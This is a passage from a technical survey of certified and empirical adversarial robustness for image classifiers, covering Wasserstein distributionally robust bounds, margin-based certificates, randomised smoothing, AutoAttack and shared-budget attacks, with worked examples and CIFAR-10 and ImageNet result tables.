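$$\Delta(t) = \max_i \; \max_{d(z,z_i)\le t}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\ell(\theta;z_i)\big\}$$

When Δ is plotted against u = tᵖ, the transport cost of the move, its least concave majorant is the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. For a W_p ball of radius ε, the worst-case expected loss exceeds the ordinary average loss by at most the height of this curve at u = εᵖ.

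An attacker may move different parts of the mass at different transport costs, and the gain from each part is at most the curve's height at that cost. Because the curve is concave, the average of these heights is at most its height at the average cost, which the budget limits to εᵖ. This proof does not require the loss to be smooth, Lipschitz or even continuous.

In the one-dimensional example, moving the point by t raises the loss by t + t²/2. For a W₂ ball, we write this in terms of the squared distance u = t², which gives √u + u/2. This is already concave, so the bound is exact at every radius. At ε = 1/2 the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 1.125, with no search for the best γ. For a W₁ ball, the increase stays as t + t²/2, which bends upwards. No finite concave curve lies above it, so the bound is infinite. This is correct because a W₁ attacker can move a tiny share of the mass extremely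 far and raise the average loss without limit.

The method can also bound errors directly, using a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. In the earlier example with every input 0.5 from the decision boundary, it gives the exact worst-case error rates for a radius of 0.05, which are 10% for W₁ and 1% for W₂. But the most fragile data point determines Δ. If one correctly classified image out of 10,000 lies 0.05 from the boundary, the bound rises to 100%, though the true worst case for W₁ is still about 10%. Chu also gives a lower bound that uses each point's own growth, so the two bounds can be far apart on varied data.

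Chu acknowledges that computing Δ for a deep network is usually intractable. The practical version replaces Δ with a looser concave curve, built up one layer at a time. This improves on a Lipschitz constant for layers whose output levels off. A sigmoid, for example, outputs values between 0 and 1 and has a steepest slope of 1/4. For an input change of 8, the Lipschitz bound on the output change is 2, while Chu's curve gives 0.96. For a change of 1, the two values are 0.25 and 0.245, so the curve barely improves the bound for small attacks. For ReLUs, linear layers and cross-entropy, the curve is just the Lipschitz constant times the distance, so an ordinary ReLU classifier gets the same loose bound as the Lipschitz constant gives.

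Chu tested the certificate mainly on a small problem, training a network with two hidden layers of 16 units to predict travel times to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 points on its road network. At a radius of 0.001, the new bound was well below the Lipschitz bound. It was also steadier during training than a gradient-based estimate, which is not a true upper bound. The MNIST experiment measured the gap between training and test accuracy, so it doesn't show how tight the certificate would be for an image classifier.

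Chu also proposes handling sampling error differently, by making the ball large enough to contain the true distribution. The network's size then matters only insofar as it affects how fast the loss can grow. But the required radius shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of examples and n is the number of input values in each. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, ten times as much data reduces the radius by only 0.3%.

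### Statistical guarantees for more kinds of attack

*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) keeps the usual kind of statistical error but allows many more transport costs. Its theorems cover the hard limit of PGD training, softer limits like those Bui and colleagues used, and attacks that change the images and then give the hardest ones more weight.

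Their first result compares the lowest worst-case loss that any network in a family can achieve on the true distribution with the lowest it can achieve on n training examples. If every loss lies between 0 and β, the probability that either value exceeds the other by 2D_n + s or more is at most

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{2 s^2 n}{\beta^2}\Big)$$

Here s is any positive number, and D_n measures how varied the family of networks is. The second result shows that a network trained to be near-optimal on the examples is also near-optimal on the true distribution, with 4D_n in place of 2D_n. Both results assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the input, with the same constant for every network in the family.

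These error terms do not depend on the size of the ball. Birrell and Shen point out that an earlier bound for W_p balls contained a term proportional to 1/r^(p−1), where r is the size of the ball. For p = 2, making the ball ten times smaller made that term ten times larger. This makes the bound unsuitable for adversarial training, where the ball is small and its size stays fixed as the amount of data grows. They also found that adversarial training adds little to the statistical error of ordinary training. With a quadratic soft limit, the unknown Lagrange multiplier adds roughly as much complexity as two extra parameters.

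However, the error bound is already very large for ordinary training. D_n contains the factor 12/√n, multiplied by an integral that grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. With a million parameters, 60,000 examples and a loss that never exceeds 1, D_n is about 40 or more. The theorem explains why training on a worst-case loss works with enough data, but it gives no useful bound for a network of this size. For one finished network, a held-out test set gives a far smaller statistical error. The harder task is still to prove that the search found the worst change to each image.

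## How margins and Wasserstein robustness are related

For a linear classifier, nobody has to search for the worst change to each input, because the worst-case expected loss over a W₁ ball has a simple formula. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, proved that with the hinge loss it equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the weights:

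$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[1-y(w\cdot x+b)\big]_+ \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+ \;+\; \varepsilon\|w\|$$

Here "sup" means a value that the attacker can get arbitrarily close to but may not reach. The formula assumes that the attacker can move inputs anywhere in space but can't change labels.

The right-hand side is almost the objective of a support vector machine for overlapping classes. The usual version penalises ‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, but for every radius ε there is a weight on the squared penalty that gives the same classifier. Training a large-margin support vector machine with that weight therefore also gives an exact defence against a W₁ attacker with radius ε.

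### A small share of the mass, moved very far

The right-hand side is an upper bound because moving an input by a distance t raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖t, and the average distance is at most ε. To get close to the bound, the attacker moves a tiny share of the mass a long way, as described in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). Take the earlier classifier with ‖w‖ = 5, a single data point with a score of 8, and ε = 0.1:

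| Share of the mass moved | Distance | Score after the move | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 2 | −2 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 10 | −42 | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 100 | −492 | 0.493 |

The limit is ε‖w‖ = 0.5. A pointwise attacker with the same ε causes no loss, because the pointwise formula has the penalty inside the hinge, which gives [1 − 8 + 0.5]₊ = 0.

Such distant inputs may not exist, because pixel values have a limited range. If this point could move no further than 2, the worst-case loss would be 0.15 instead of 0.5. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues handle limited ranges exactly, but they must solve a larger optimisation problem instead of using the simple formula.

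They also doubt the assumption that labels are always right. Suppose flipping a label counts as moving an input by a distance of 1. Flipping the label of the example point raises its loss from 0 to 9, so the attacker's best move is to flip the labels of a tenth of the mass, which gives an average loss of 0.9. The penalty on ‖w‖ does not cover this attack.

The attacker needs no extreme moves if some point already has a positive hinge loss. Adding a second point with a score of 0.5 makes the average loss before the attack 0.25. The attacker can use the whole budget to move this point by 0.2, which raises its loss from 0.5 to 1.5. The average is then 0.75, which equals 0.25 + ε‖w‖. The pointwise attacker can only raise the average to 0.5.

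Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved that if every choice of weights leaves some training point with a score margin below 1, the W₁ attacker gains nothing from splitting points. The W₁ attacker is then equivalent to the one Xu and colleagues studied, which has a single budget for the whole training set. Logistic loss never meets the corresponding condition because it never reaches its maximum slope, only approaching it as the score goes to minus infinity.

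Linear regression shows what happens between W₂ and W∞. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, considered squared error for every p from 2 to infinity. If rᵢ is the error on example i and β the weights, the worst-case loss is

$$\sup\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\le\varepsilon^p$$

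Each example gets its own limit tᵢ, and the limits share one budget. At p = ∞ every limit is ε, which gives ordinary adversarial training. At p = 2 the penalty is again outside the sum, and the worst-case loss is (RMSE + ε‖β‖)², where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. With errors of 1 and 7 and ε‖β‖ = 1, the worst-case loss is (5 + 1)² = 36 for W₂ and (2² + 8²)/2 = 34 for W∞. For p below 2 the worst-case loss is infinite, because squared error grows faster than the pth power of the distance moved.

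### Deep networks

The upper-bound half of the argument works for any loss with a Lipschitz constant. Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, applied it to deep networks, bounding the worst-case loss over a W₁ ball by

$$\text{average loss} \;+\; \varepsilon\cdot L_{\text{loss}}\cdot L_1L_2\cdots L_n$$

where L₁, …, Lₙ are the Lipschitz constants of the layers and L_loss is that of the loss as a function of the scores. For cross-entropy, L_loss is at most √2. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a product bound of 12 million therefore gets a penalty of more than two million at a radius of 0.141. If the product is 1, the penalty is 0.2.

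If a network's Lipschitz constant is fixed at 1, the penalty does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. Minimising an ordinary margin loss in such a network therefore also minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss over a W₁ ball, whatever the ball's radius. In this sense, large-margin training of 1-Lipschitz networks is a form of Wasserstein robust training, although the bound may be loose.

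How loose the formula is depends on the shape of the loss. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* that the formula is exact for any data if the loss is convex in the input. The hinge loss of a linear classifier is convex, but the loss of a deep network generally isn't.

The equality fails if the hinge loss is capped at 1. In the single-point example, the attacker then gains nothing by pushing mass beyond the decision boundary, which is 1.6 away. The best attack moves 0.1/1.6 = 6.25% of the mass to the boundary, for an average loss of 0.0625. The formula gives 0.5, eight times the actual value.

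Cranko and colleagues also bounded the possible overshoot, using the largest convex function that lies below the loss. For the capped hinge loss that function is zero everywhere, so their theorem allows the overshoot to be as large as the entire penalty of 0.5. In their experiment, however, the penalised loss was close to the loss that PGD found for 100 random classifiers, generated from Gaussian kernels centred on MNIST digits. Since PGD can only underestimate the worst-case loss and the penalised loss can only overestimate it, both must have been close to it. But these classifiers were simple random functions, not trained deep networks.

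### Spending the budget on the nearest points

The 6.25% is also the largest share of errors that the attacker can cause, and it depends only on the budget and the distance to the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, showed that this is true of any classifier, however complicated. Let dᵢ be the distance from point i to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, with dᵢ = 0 if it already gets point i wrong. Then the worst-case error for n equally weighted points is

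$$\max_v\; \sum_{i=1}^n v_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le v_i\le \frac1n,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n d_i^{\,p}\,v_i\le\varepsilon^p$$

where vᵢ is the mass that the attacker moves from point i into an error. This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity and may take part of an item. Every error is worth the same, so the attacker starts with the nearest point and continues outwards until the budget runs out.

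Suppose that ten points are at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and, for the other seven, 1. With ε = 0.05, the W₁ budget is 0.05 and the W₂ budget is 0.05² = 0.0025:

| Distance | W₁ cost of the whole point | Mass moved under W₁ | W₂ cost of the whole point | Mass moved under W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.004 | 3.75% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4% | 0.025 | 0 |
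| 1 (each of seven) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | | 24% | | 13.75% |

A pointwise attacker with ε = 0.05 causes no errors, because every point is further away than that.

The same ordering appears in the 18-layer ResNet that Le and colleagues attacked with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The strongest attacks they tried left it with 55.5% accuracy under W∞, 25.2% under W₂ and 12.9% under W₁.

The knapsack problem has a dual that brings back the hinge loss. For W₁, the worst-case error is

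$$\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\varepsilon t+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[1-t\,d_i\big]_+\Big\}$$

At t = 2, the ten points give 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.24, which is the exact worst case. The distance to an error replaces the score margin, and points more than 1/t = 0.5 from an error contribute nothing.

Rescaling a linear classifier's weights so that ‖w‖ = t makes each t·dᵢ equal to the point's score margin, or zero if the point is misclassified. The formula becomes ε‖w‖ plus the average ramp loss, which is Ho-Nguyen and Wright's name for the hinge loss capped at 1. Minimising this sum minimises the worst-case error itself, whereas the ordinary hinge loss is only a surrogate for the error.

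Because of the cap, the ramp loss isn't convex, so gradient descent could get stuck. In their experiments it seemed to find the best solution anyway, and they proved that it does for one family of symmetric distributions. The cap also limits the influence of wrong labels, since a mislabelled point far from the boundary has a loss of 1 however far away it is. Classifiers trained with the ramp loss handled such points better than those trained with the hinge loss.

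### When robustness selects the largest margin

If the radius ε is small enough, the W₁ attacker only has the budget to attack the point nearest the decision boundary. When some classifier separates the data perfectly, the worst-case error is ε divided by that point's distance to the boundary, so the most robust classifier maximizes this distance. The original support vector machine does the same, but Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved the result for any family of classifiers. If no classifier in the family is perfect, the most robust one has the largest distance between its boundary and the nearest correctly classified point, among the classifiers that make the fewest errors.

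Pointwise robustness, by contrast, does not favor the larger margin when two classifiers both keep every point further than ε from the boundary, because a pointwise attacker causes no errors with either.

However, the W₁ result needs a very small radius ε. With n equally weighted points and a largest possible margin of γ*, it holds for ε below γ*/n. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST and a margin of 1, this bound is less than 0.00002.

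At larger radii the attacker reaches more points, and their distances matter too. Compare the classifier in the table with another whose ten points are all at a distance of 0.15:

| W₁ radius | Error with distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 | Error with all distances 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 33.3% |

The second classifier has the larger margin, but it is the more robust of the two only at radii below 0.03.

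Ho-Nguyen and Wright describe what replaces the margin using conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes in a stated share of cases. Here the worst outcomes are the shortest distances. The worst-case error is at most a share s exactly when

$$s \times (\text{average distance of the nearest share } s) \;\ge\; \varepsilon$$

In the ten-point example, the nearest 24% of the mass has an average distance of 0.208, and 0.24 × 0.208 = 0.05. If 24% is the lowest worst-case error that any classifier in the family can achieve at this radius, the most robust classifiers maximize the average distance of the nearest 24%. The radius determines how many points this objective includes, and it lies between the objective of a support vector machine, which depends only on the nearest point, and that of MMA training, which averages over all correctly classified points.

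### From certified radii to a distributional certificate

The distances dᵢ are unknown for a deep network, but a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, as Brau and colleagues explain. If we replace each dᵢ with a certified radius rᵢ, or with zero if the network misclassifies the image, we never overestimate how far an attack must move the image. This replacement cannot lower the optimal value of the knapsack problem, so the new value is a proved upper bound on the error under every distribution in the ball.

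Certified radii that underestimate the true distances make the bounds looser. If each certified radius in the ten-point example were half the true distance, the bound for W₁ would be 32% instead of 24%, and the bound for W₂ would be 22% instead of 13.75%.

There is an even simpler version that needs only one published number. Let A(r) be the certified accuracy at radius r. To cause an error on any of the images that count towards A(r), the attacker must move mass by at least r, at a cost of at least rᵖ per unit of mass. A budget of εᵖ therefore affects at most a share (ε/r)ᵖ, and

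$$\text{accuracy anywhere in the ball} \;\ge\; A(r)-\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^p$$

The small CIFAR-10 network that Lai and colleagues trained with logit annealing had a certified accuracy of 63.4% at a radius of 36/255. For ε = 0.05, its accuracy is therefore at least 28.0% anywhere in the W₁ ball around the test set and at least 50.9% in the W₂ ball. Under a pointwise attack of size 0.05, it is at least 63.4%. Using the full list of radii would improve the W₁ and W₂ bounds. If the test images weren't used in training, the guarantees also hold with 99.9% confidence for a ball around the distribution the images came from, after subtracting another 1.9 percentage points.

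Unlike the penalty-based certificate, this one bounds errors directly and doesn't depend on a search for the worst change or on a smooth loss. It seems the more practical way to certify a deep network against a shared budget, even though the network wasn't trained using a Wasserstein ball. Any mistake in the radii, such as one caused by an underestimated Lipschitz constant, carries over to the certificate.

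The W₁ certificate of Kumar and colleagues doesn't need certified radii. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added once to each image, the certificate subtracts only 4 percentage points for ε = 0.05, because moving an image a short distance can only slightly raise the probability that the noisy classifier misclassifies it. The simple formula above subtracts 35 points because it allows for the possibility that every certified image lies just 0.141 from an error.

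The two starting accuracies differ, though. The 4 points are subtracted from the accuracy on single noisy images, which may be well below the accuracy of a network that sees clean ones. Computing the certificate for a whole dataset takes roughly as many noisy samples as ordinary randomised smoothing needs for one image.

### A margin classifier from the Wasserstein distance itself

The W₁ distance is also connected to margins through its own definition. By a result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the least average cost of moving one distribution onto another equals

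$$W_1(P_+,P_-)=\sup_{f\text{ 1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_+}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{P_-}[f]$$

One direction is easy to see. If a plan moves mass from x to z, then f(x) − f(z) is at most the distance from x to z, so the difference in averages can't exceed the average distance that any plan moves the mass. The same inequality, applied to a loss function, gives the Lipschitz penalty for deep networks.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, let P₊ and P₋ be the two classes of a classification problem. The best f is then a 1-Lipschitz score that is as high as possible on one class and as low as possible on the other, which sounds like an ideal margin classifier. (This is a distance between the two classes. It has nothing to do with a ball of shifted data.)

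On its own, this score classifies badly. Its aim is to separate the averages of the two classes, and it may sacrifice individual points to do so. Four positions on a line are enough to show the problem, with the score shifted so that zero is halfway between the two class averages:

| Class and position | Share of its class | Score from duality alone | Score with a hinge loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
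| + at 0 | 60% | 6.7 | 1 |
| − at 2 | 50% | 4.7 (wrong) | −1 |
| + at 6 | 40% | 0.7 | 1 |
| − at 20 | 50% | −13.3 | −13 |

The first score falls by 1 per unit of distance along the whole line, because that gives the largest difference in averages, 8.6. No threshold could fix the error, since the negative point at 2 scores higher than the positive point at 6.

Serrurier and colleagues therefore add a hinge loss, with a weight λ:

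$$\min_{f\text{ 1-Lipschitz}}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_-}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{P_+}[f]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-y f(x)\big]_+$$

The last column of the table gives the solution for any λ above 0.5. All four points are on the correct side, and the difference in averages falls only from 8.6 to 8.0. With the hinge loss alone, a point would stop affecting training once its margin exceeded 1. The duality term keeps rewarding larger margins, which is why the point at 20 still has a score of −13.

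They proved that this problem is still a form of optimal transport, in which nearby pairs of points from opposite classes, the hardest to classify, may get more than their usual weight. They also proved that if the classes are balanced and always more than 2ε apart, the best function with Lipschitz constant 1/ε makes no errors.

Since f is 1-Lipschitz and the boundary is where f = 0, |f(x)| is a certified radius. In the example, the radius for the point at 20 is exactly its distance to the boundary at 7. Under some technical conditions, there is a best f whose slope has size 1 almost everywhere, which should keep |f(x)| close to the true distance. With several classes, the method trains one such score per class, and the certified radius is half the gap between the top two scores.

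The clearest results are on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect eyeglasses. Serrurier and colleagues ran three kinds of ℓ2 attack on 500 test images. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging of the three:

| Training | Unmodified images | Attack size 2 | Attack size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.0% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
| 1-Lipschitz, hinge loss | 97.2% | 80.8% | 29.5% |
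| 1-Lipschitz, cross-entropy | 94.5% | 79.0% | 32.8% |
| 1-Lipschitz, hinge loss with duality term | 96.1% | 87.4% | 56.4% |

Adding the duality term to the hinge loss lowered accuracy on unmodified images by about one percentage point but nearly doubled accuracy under the larger attack. Attacks on this network changed the images in ways people could recognise, drawing or erasing something like glasses around the eyes.

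These results still cover only particular attacks, and |f(x)| could be too large to be a valid certified radius for these networks. Serrurier and colleagues divide the weights by an average correction factor to account for the way convolutions reuse them, and they acknowledge that this does not strictly bound the Lipschitz constant. Exactly orthogonal convolutions would give a strict bound, and the values of |f(x)| for correctly classified images could then be used directly in the knapsack problem.

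## Certified guarantees compared with empirical defences

Both kinds of defence have improved greatly since the early tests on MNIST. LipNeXt, the 1-Lipschitz network that shifts channels instead of using convolutions, now gives deterministic certificates on ImageNet. For empirical defences, the best CIFAR-10 result comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which trained a very large network adversarially, mostly on generated images. Brau and colleagues still gave this result as the record in 2026.

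Recent versions of randomised smoothing pass each noisy copy of an image through a diffusion model, which removes most of the noise before the classifier votes. The diffusion model sometimes misestimates the noise and produces an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adapts adversarial training to this problem by training the classifier on the worst of these errors. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

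| Defence | Dataset | Norm and radius | Unmodified images | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proof |
| The same network | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proof |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Proof |
| LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof |
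| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 57% | 37% | Proof with a small chance of error |
| Smoothing with a denoiser (2025) | MNIST | ℓ2, 1.25 | not given | 92.0% | Proof with a small chance of error |
| Adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack failed |

Only two methods in the table share a dataset, a norm and a radius. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, smoothing certified 37% of images and LipNeXt 22.4%. The smoothing result is from 2019, and denoisers have since improved on it. Smoothing is therefore well ahead at large radii, provided a small chance of a false certificate is acceptable.

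### What AutoAttack does

The 73.7% in the last row is the share of test images that the network classified correctly and that AutoAttack could not get it to misclassify. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy climbs the usual loss and shortens its own steps when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with a ratio of score differences does the same with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
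- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within ε.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's outputs, so a defence cannot stop it by making the gradients useless.

The loss in the second attack is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{k\ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

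where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For a cat picture with scores of 3, 2 and 0, the loss is −1/3. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −1/3, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy would vanish.

None of the attacks needs tuning for a particular network, which makes results from different papers easier to compare. Combining them makes the test stronger. Le and colleagues ran them on an adversarially trained 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 with 84.6% accuracy on unmodified images. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 58.4% with cross-entropy and 57.6% with the score ratio, and the full package reduced it to 55.5%. The package took 104 minutes on an H100, a fast data-centre chip. A newer attack that works on the score margin came within half a percentage point of the package's result in about two minutes.

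### Why the rows cannot simply be ranked

The table's figures for LipNeXt (81.7%) and the adversarially trained network (73.7%) are not directly comparable, because they are for very different attackers. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than 12 times LipNeXt's radius of 36/255 (0.14). A certificate for that radius covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to 0.65 of a brightness step (36/√3072).

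Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general rule. For inputs with d values, a certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm guarantees an ℓq radius of

$$r \cdot \min\{d^{\,1/q-1/p},\,1\}$$

An ℓ2 certificate weakens most against an ℓ∞ attacker, and it weakens more as the image gets larger. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, however, neither ball contains the other. The ℓ2 ball allows one value to change by 36 steps, while the ℓ∞ ball allows at most 8.

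Image files usually store brightness in whole steps, which gives another way to picture the certified radii. Changing k values by one step each moves an image by √k/255, so a radius of 36/255 covers such changes in up to 36² = 1,296 values:

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Dataset | Largest ℓ∞ ball inside it | Values that can change by one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.65/255 | 1,296 of 3,072 |
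| 72/255 | CIFAR-10 | 1.30/255 | all 3,072 |
| 108/255 | CIFAR-10 | 1.95/255 | all 3,072 |
| 36/255 | ImageNet | 0.09/255 | 1,296 of 150,528 |
| 1 | ImageNet | 0.66/255 | 65,025 of 150,528 |

The ImageNet figures are for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 72/255 is 68.6%, so for about two thirds of the test images, changing each pixel value by at most one step cannot cause an error.

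To cover the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74, which requires a score margin of about 2.46 in a 1-Lipschitz network. No training image in the experiment by Lai and colleagues had a margin above 2.0, so a network like theirs would certify no images at that radius.

Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. LipNeXt's true robust accuracy at 36/255 is between 81.7% and 92.7%, whereas the adversarially trained network's at 8/255 is known only to be at most 73.7%. If both figures were for the same norm and radius, a certified 81.7% against an attacked 73.7% would show that the certified network is more robust. A certified 70% against an attacked 74% would be inconclusive, because either network could be more robust.

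Even among certified networks, the ranking can depend on the radius. Without generated training data, a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, and an older design called AOL certified 64.0%. At 108/255, AOL certified more, 49.0% compared with 43.3%, but its accuracy on unmodified images was only 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

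A perturbation limit of 8/255 is also large enough to make some of the test images hard for people to recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. The people were right about 64% of the time. They also mislabelled some of the unmodified versions, but their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked ones.

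An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a recognisable example of that class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

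Assuming the three participants would have labelled all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90%. The study was very small, and the participants were members of the research team. The attacks were aimed at the network, so we can infer little from the result about how people would do against attacks aimed at them. Still, it's good evidence that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark.

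A certified region can also include invalid images, in which case the certificate proves that the network still predicts "horse" for a picture that no longer shows a horse. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better, although the radii in the table are probably too small for this to happen often.

### Attacks with a shared budget

All the results so far are for pointwise attackers. The attack that Le and colleagues built for a shared Wasserstein budget has two stages.

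The first stage searches for the misclassified point nearest to each correctly classified image. For CIFAR-10, the program picks the three rival classes with the highest scores. For each, it moves the image in steps of ε/4 in the direction that most raises the rival's score relative to the correct class's score. If the network misclassifies the image within 16 steps, the program repeatedly halves the gap between the last correct point and the first wrong one to get close to the boundary. It keeps the nearest misclassified point it finds.

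The second stage decides how much of each image's mass to send to its error. This is the knapsack problem again, with the distances found by the search in place of the true ones, and a linear program solves it exactly. These are the accuracies left at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using the same search for every kind of attack:

| CIFAR-10 network | Unmodified images | Pointwise | W₂ | W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
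| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained 18-layer ResNet | 84.6% | 58.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best | 93.7% | 76.1% | 42.6% | 28.5% |

The values in the pointwise column are slightly higher than AutoAttack's results (55.5% for the ResNet and 73.7% for the larger network) because the search looks for nearby errors and is not the strongest attack at a fixed limit.

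The steep fall from the pointwise column to the W₁ column shows that many of the images that survive the pointwise search are close to an error. For the ResNet, 45.7% of the test images withstood the pointwise search but fell to the W₁ attack. The attack's whole budget is an average distance of ε across the test set, so the errors for these images are at most 2.2ε away on average. A defence that looks fairly good at 8/255 may have little robustness left at 16/255.

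Every figure in the table is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The distribution that the attack builds lies within the ball, so the worst case is at least that bad, and it could be worse if the search missed a nearer error, as it sometimes does. On an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100, Le and colleagues' search reduced accuracy to 2.0% under W₁, but candidates from Bai and colleagues' earlier attack reduced it to 0%.

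A certified network instead has a lower bound on its accuracy. Given LipNeXt's certified accuracies at radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, the knapsack calculation guarantees at least 57.4% accuracy anywhere in a W₁ ball of ℓ2 radius 0.05 around the CIFAR-10 test set, and at least 69.2% in the corresponding W₂ ball. This radius is far smaller than the one in the attacks above.

### Training, data and running costs

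Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it runs an attack on every image before the network learns from it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each update takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though it only sorts tiny photographs into ten classes.

To see how far more computation could go, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the loss:

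$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that depend partly on how realistic the images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E stays constant. With perfectly realistic images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about the same as the estimate for people. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s.

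That prediction extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure deserves little trust. It also assumes current training methods, which can be improved. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the network's size to the amount of data and reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with 79 million parameters. The previous best network reached 70.7% with the same amount of computation and more than three times as many parameters.

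Lipschitz networks can be trained without generating attacks, which saves computation. Keeping their weights orthogonal used to take up much of the computation saved, but LipNeXt's design avoids most of that work. On eight H100s, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet. Lai and colleagues' network, with only 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes, partly because its Fourier transforms cannot take full advantage of fast 16-bit arithmetic.

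Generated images help both kinds of defence. Bartoldson and colleagues mixed seven generated images with each real one, and a network trained on generated images alone still reached 71.7% under AutoAttack. For the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, Hu and colleagues found that the benefit grew with the radius:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 85.0% | 88.2% |
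| Certified at 36/255 | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| Certified at 72/255 | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| Certified at 108/255 | 43.3% | 54.9% |

Larger networks overfit without the extra training images. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. When the extra images were included, increasing its size up to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at every radius.

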